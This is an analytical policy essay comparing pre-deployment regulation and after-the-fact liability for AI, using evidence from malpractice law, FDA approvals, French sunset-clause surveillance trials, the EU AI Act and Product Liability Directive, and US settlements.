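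The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for using insurance widely to improve how companies manage AI risk. Cyber insurers already send applicants long questionnaires about their security and require basic controls. The same approach works for AI if insurers can tell which controls prevent harm, but they have few past claims to learn from.

### Evidence from medicine and consumer products

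Economists have studied deterrence in older fields for decades, with mostly disappointing results for lawsuits. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between doctors' liability risk and mortality, and five found limited evidence of one.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty cannot sue over their treatment but their relatives can. Doctors there spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of a suit apparently led to extra tests and treatment rather than better results. Polinsky and Shavell looked at small aircraft, cars and vaccines and found little evidence that product liability had reduced accidents.

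These findings apply only partly to AI. The medical studies mostly compare places with stronger and weaker liability, so they provide little evidence about what happens without any. Doctors are also insured, at premiums that seldom depend on their own record, while OpenAI pays its own lawyers and bears the damage to its reputation. And doctors and carmakers work under licences or safety standards, so lawsuits have less left to improve than they might with chatbots.

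Claims can also improve safety by showing a profession what goes wrong. From 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists collected insurers' files on finished malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries in an early batch, a pattern no single verdict had shown. Monitors for oxygen and carbon dioxide became standard. The confidential chatbot settlements could serve the same purpose if the companies or their insurers let researchers read the files.

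### The cost of delay

Reviewing AI systems before deployment may delay good ones as well as stop bad ones. The clearest figures on such delays come from medicines. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, which shortened approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the agency approved in that period and later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. Because the agency kept its standard of proof while shortening the wait, these figures support having well-staffed regulators more than having none.

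For most AI systems, the losses are harder to value than for a life-saving drug. Meta's assistant reached the EU about nine months after the company paused its training plans there, and nobody has measured what Europeans missed or were spared. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the European data protection law, and found that the arrival of new ones fell by half. They estimate that users lost about a third of the benefit they had got from apps. That estimate covers the whole law, of which prior consultation is a tiny part, and leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained.

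Lawsuits can have the same effect. In JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), a commentator warns that strict liability could discourage AI systems whose benefits go unnoticed in any one case. There is good evidence of a similar effect in medical implants. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the chemical companies that had supplied the raw material, and suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patents for implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical technologies. Congress protected the suppliers in 1998.

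A company that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position to those suppliers, since thousands of other firms build products on the model. If courts made the company pay for everything that went wrong in those products, it might refuse customers in medicine or care, where the claims would be largest. But the effect of liability depends on its size. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that American manufacturers spent more on research as their liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, and cut back only where the costs were very high.

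## Can the two be combined?

Reviewers who assess an AI system before deployment lack evidence from its use, while courts often have that evidence but no agreed standard to compare it with. Legislators have tried to give reviewers the evidence and courts a standard by making laws expire after an evaluation, requiring companies to report accidents, and letting judges treat a company's violation of a safety rule as evidence against it.

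### Laws with an end date

Since 2003, Article 37-1 of the French Constitution has allowed statutes and decrees to contain experimental provisions for a limited purpose and a limited time. In 2004 the Constitutional Council accepted that an experiment may temporarily treat people unequally, provided Parliament defines its purpose and conditions precisely enough. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said that, in principle, an experiment cannot begin with a plan to make the measure permanent. Article 72 gives local authorities a separate power to depart from national rules, but according to a 2020 bill in the Sénat, few experiments had used it.

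Governments do not always wait for a trial's results before expanding a policy. In 2007 France began testing a new income supplement, the RSA, in volunteer departments, for up to three years. Parliament extended it to the whole country in December 2008, and the evaluators published their final report in May 2009.

The evaluators of the Olympic cameras reported in January 2025, about two months before the trial expired. But Parliament acted on the parts of the findings that favoured continuing. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills as well as judging cases, saw no constitutional objection. According to its 2026 opinion on the RIPOST bill, it had found in May 2025 that simply renewing the trial was an adequate response to the evaluation, and that Parliament could decide at the end of the new period whether to drop or keep the technique. In the same 2025 advice, it criticised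 the government's impact study for not reporting well enough on how the 2024 Olympic measures had worked.

Parliament passed that renewal on 5 February 2026, with an end date of December 2027 and a new evaluation due by September 2027. Five weeks later, on 12 March, the data protection regulator gave its opinion on the RIPOST bill, which would extend the trial to 2030. This second extension cannot have been a response to the second evaluation, because nobody had carried it out. The government's July 2026 amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026), also changed 2027 to 2030 in what appears to be the clause setting the deadline for the report.

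The government had a real argument for continuing the trial. Dumont and de La Gontrie point out that the software had run for only 29 days during the Games and seldom for more than two or three days at other events. The two senators also recommended trying it beyond sporting and cultural events. The amendment cites their advice and gives an international summit and a tourist site as examples of where the software might now run. The evaluation thus influenced the design of the next trial, but not the decision whether to hold one.

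Parliament could have tied that choice to a result. For example, a rule that a task lapses if more than half of its alerts are false would have ended the detection of abandoned objects on both the railway and the metro. The rule would also have needed a test of missed events, because users might have raised the software's thresholds until it produced few alerts of any kind. Missed events are harder to test for, but staff could do so by staging incidents, as the evaluators had wanted.

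An American surveillance programme shows that putting an end date on a legal power can work. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a suit by the ACLU, that the statute did not authorise the collection. The statute was due to expire weeks later, and Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one. The agency later closed the narrower programme, which had cost about $100 million and produced new information only twice, and the legal power lapsed in March 2020. The court ruling probably mattered as much as the expiry date, because renewing the old programme would have required Congress to authorise openly what the judges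 had just found unlawful.

The French format is spreading. A bill adopted by the Assemblée nationale would allow "experimental" use of camera software against theft in shops until the end of 2027.

### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a trial that a company runs under a regulator's supervision, usually before it sells the product. Under the EU's AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan for what the company will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The authority gives guidance during the trial and can stop it if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report, which other regulators must take into account when the company seeks approval. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaches during the trial, but it remains liable to anyone it injures.

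Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the amendment also creates a sandbox at EU level. Spain set up its own sandbox before the AI Act required it and chose 12 projects in 2025.

The best-studied sandbox is the one that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. Investors seem to value the regulator's attention, but the study did not measure whether the firms' customers suffered less harm. Sandboxes also attract companies that are willing to be watched, so an employer that secretly scores applicants is unlikely to apply.

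### Monitoring and incident reports

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell the maker about risks they notice. The maker must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify.

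| Device | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Incident reports on the most powerful general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| At least one national sandbox in each country | By 2 August 2027 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for listed high-risk uses | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
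| The same for AI in regulated products | In practice from 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* explains that the last two dates come from the Omnibus. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their makers change the design significantly. It originally gave makers and users of older systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A welfare agency's existing fraud score could therefore run for years without an incident report.

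These duties are new, so evidence of how well they work has to come from elsewhere. In June 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of impact. The agency's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which led to the 2023 recall, reviewed 956 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal and involving foreseeable misuse by drivers. A jury hearing one case could not have seen that pattern. In April 2024 the agency opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked, after about 20 crashes of cars with the updated software.

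Even these reports were incomplete. Tesla generally received data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and the agency estimated that airbags deploy in about 18% of police-reported crashes. Carmakers whose vehicles transmit less data learn of even fewer crashes. Chatbot companies have complete records of conversations but usually do not learn what users did afterwards, and the rejection of a job applicant does not appear in records the way an accident does. Under the Act, the maker also judges whether its system probably caused the incident, so monitoring, like prior consultation, depends partly on self-assessment.

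### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires courts to consider safety rules when deciding whether a product is defective. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

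Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients by urgency, and a patient is badly injured because it ranked her too low. She must show that the software was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets.

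The court must presume that the software was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the claimant shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

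The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update it controlled, or its failure to supply one needed for safety. This suits software much better than the older rule, under which a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the product had no defect when it was sold.

However, the presumption based on broken rules can link the two routes only once those rules are in force. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so victims must also wait longer before they can rely on a breach of them. The patient in the example could use the safety rules for medical software, which have existed for years, but someone injured by another listed system in early 2027 may have no such rules to rely on.

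The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss, so it excludes most of the people scored by employers, landlords and welfare agencies. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours had injured a reader. A European family suing over a chatbot's advice could therefore face a dispute over whether words count as a product, which American judges have not settled.

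The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered some of these other harms. It would have applied to fault-based claims against the makers and users of AI systems. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty, including some duties under the AI Act, had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that autumn. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination must still rely on data protection and equality laws and on each country's rules of proof.

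### Broken statutes in American courts

American courts have a similar device called negligence per se. If a company breaks a safety statute without an excuse, and the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident, the company counts as careless. Some states treat the breach only as evidence that a jury may weigh. An English case from 1874 shows why the kind of accident matters. Waves washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The sheep's owner lost the lawsuit because Parliament had required the pens to stop the spread of disease.

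The limit matters for AI because many of the new rules require paperwork. A company that skipped an impact assessment can argue that its software would have caused the injury anyway. The claimant has a much easier case if the law required a specific safeguard. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, so the statute will combine a rule, a right to sue and a source of data.

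### Approval as a shield

Federal approval can block later lawsuits. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a full review of its safety and effectiveness. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law therefore blocked his claims under state law, a result called pre-emption. But in 1996 the Court had let suits proceed over devices cleared as equivalent to older ones, because that process did not really examine their safety. Most medical devices with AI have reached the market by that easier route, so most of their makers lack the stronger protection that full approval gives.

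The Court's reasoning in *Riegel* resembles OpenAI's argument about one death among millions of users. Juries see the injured patient, while the regulator also considers the patients whom the device helps. But a regulator decides with the evidence available on the day of approval. When the Court refused a drug company similar protection in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it noted that state suits uncover unknown hazards and that the agency has limited resources to monitor drugs on the market. The evidence from AI devices supports the Court's reasoning in *Wyeth* on this point, since so many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

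Protecting developers from lawsuits is easier to defend when a regulator has examined the risk that caused the injury. Some proposals would require much less. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect AI developers from many suits over professionals' use of their products if the developers wrote and published documents about the model and its limitations. By contrast, American courts ordinarily treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, and the European directive protects a manufacturer for complying with the law only if the law required the defective feature.

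Federal officials have also tried to override state AI laws without putting a federal review in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, with some exceptions, but the Senate removed it. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that, as Herbosch notes, set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that the administration thinks obstruct innovation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considers unduly burdensome, while leaving room for general protections such as those for children.

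The task force can cancel a state law only by persuading a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Meanwhile, states have continued to act. Connecticut's law on automated hiring took effect in October 2026, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI that month. Supporters of a single national rule reasonably complain about fifty sets of paperwork. A federal standard could solve that problem while still allowing injury suits, as federal car safety law mostly does.

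### Lawsuits that end in advance rules

A lawsuit can also produce a rule for future use, as Robert Williams's did in Detroit. A more ambitious example is the suit that the US Justice Department settled with Meta in June 2022, which alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements to different groups unequally. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it, and an independent reviewer checked the results. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. These rules mattered far more than the penalty, which the Fair Housing Act limited to $115,054.

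The Federal Trade Commission went further against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters thousands of times. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and requires it to assess the risks of any other automated biometric security system before deploying it. In effect, one company must now do the kind of impact assessment that European law requires more generally.

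Such rules bind only the company or city that was sued, and they expire. The Meta agreement was due to end in June 2026, and Detroit's runs for four years. Judges can impose rules by injunction when the parties don't agree, but since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) a federal judge generally cannot use one to protect people beyond the plaintiffs, except in a class action. Settlements also reflect what two parties could accept. Only Meta had the data and engineers needed to design the remedy in its case, which made the independent reviewer so important.

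### Paying twice

Combining the two routes means paying for both, which is hardest for small companies. In 2021 the Commission estimated that bringing a high-risk system worth €170,000 into line with the AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification and €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight where needed. In the first year, that adds up to 8% to 13% of the system's value. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000. Unlike a large company, a start-up with one product can't spread that cost over many products. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), published by ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the Omnibus, calls the original high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies.

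Part of the second cost disappears if the same records serve both purposes. The test results and logs a company keeps for a regulator are largely what a European court would order it to disclose, and the company can use good records to rebut a presumption of defect. The savings depend on the records measuring performance. A table of error rates by age group is useful to the regulator, the injured person and the company's own engineers, but a long assessment that says staff will "monitor for bias" costs money to write before deployment and proves nothing in a later lawsuit.
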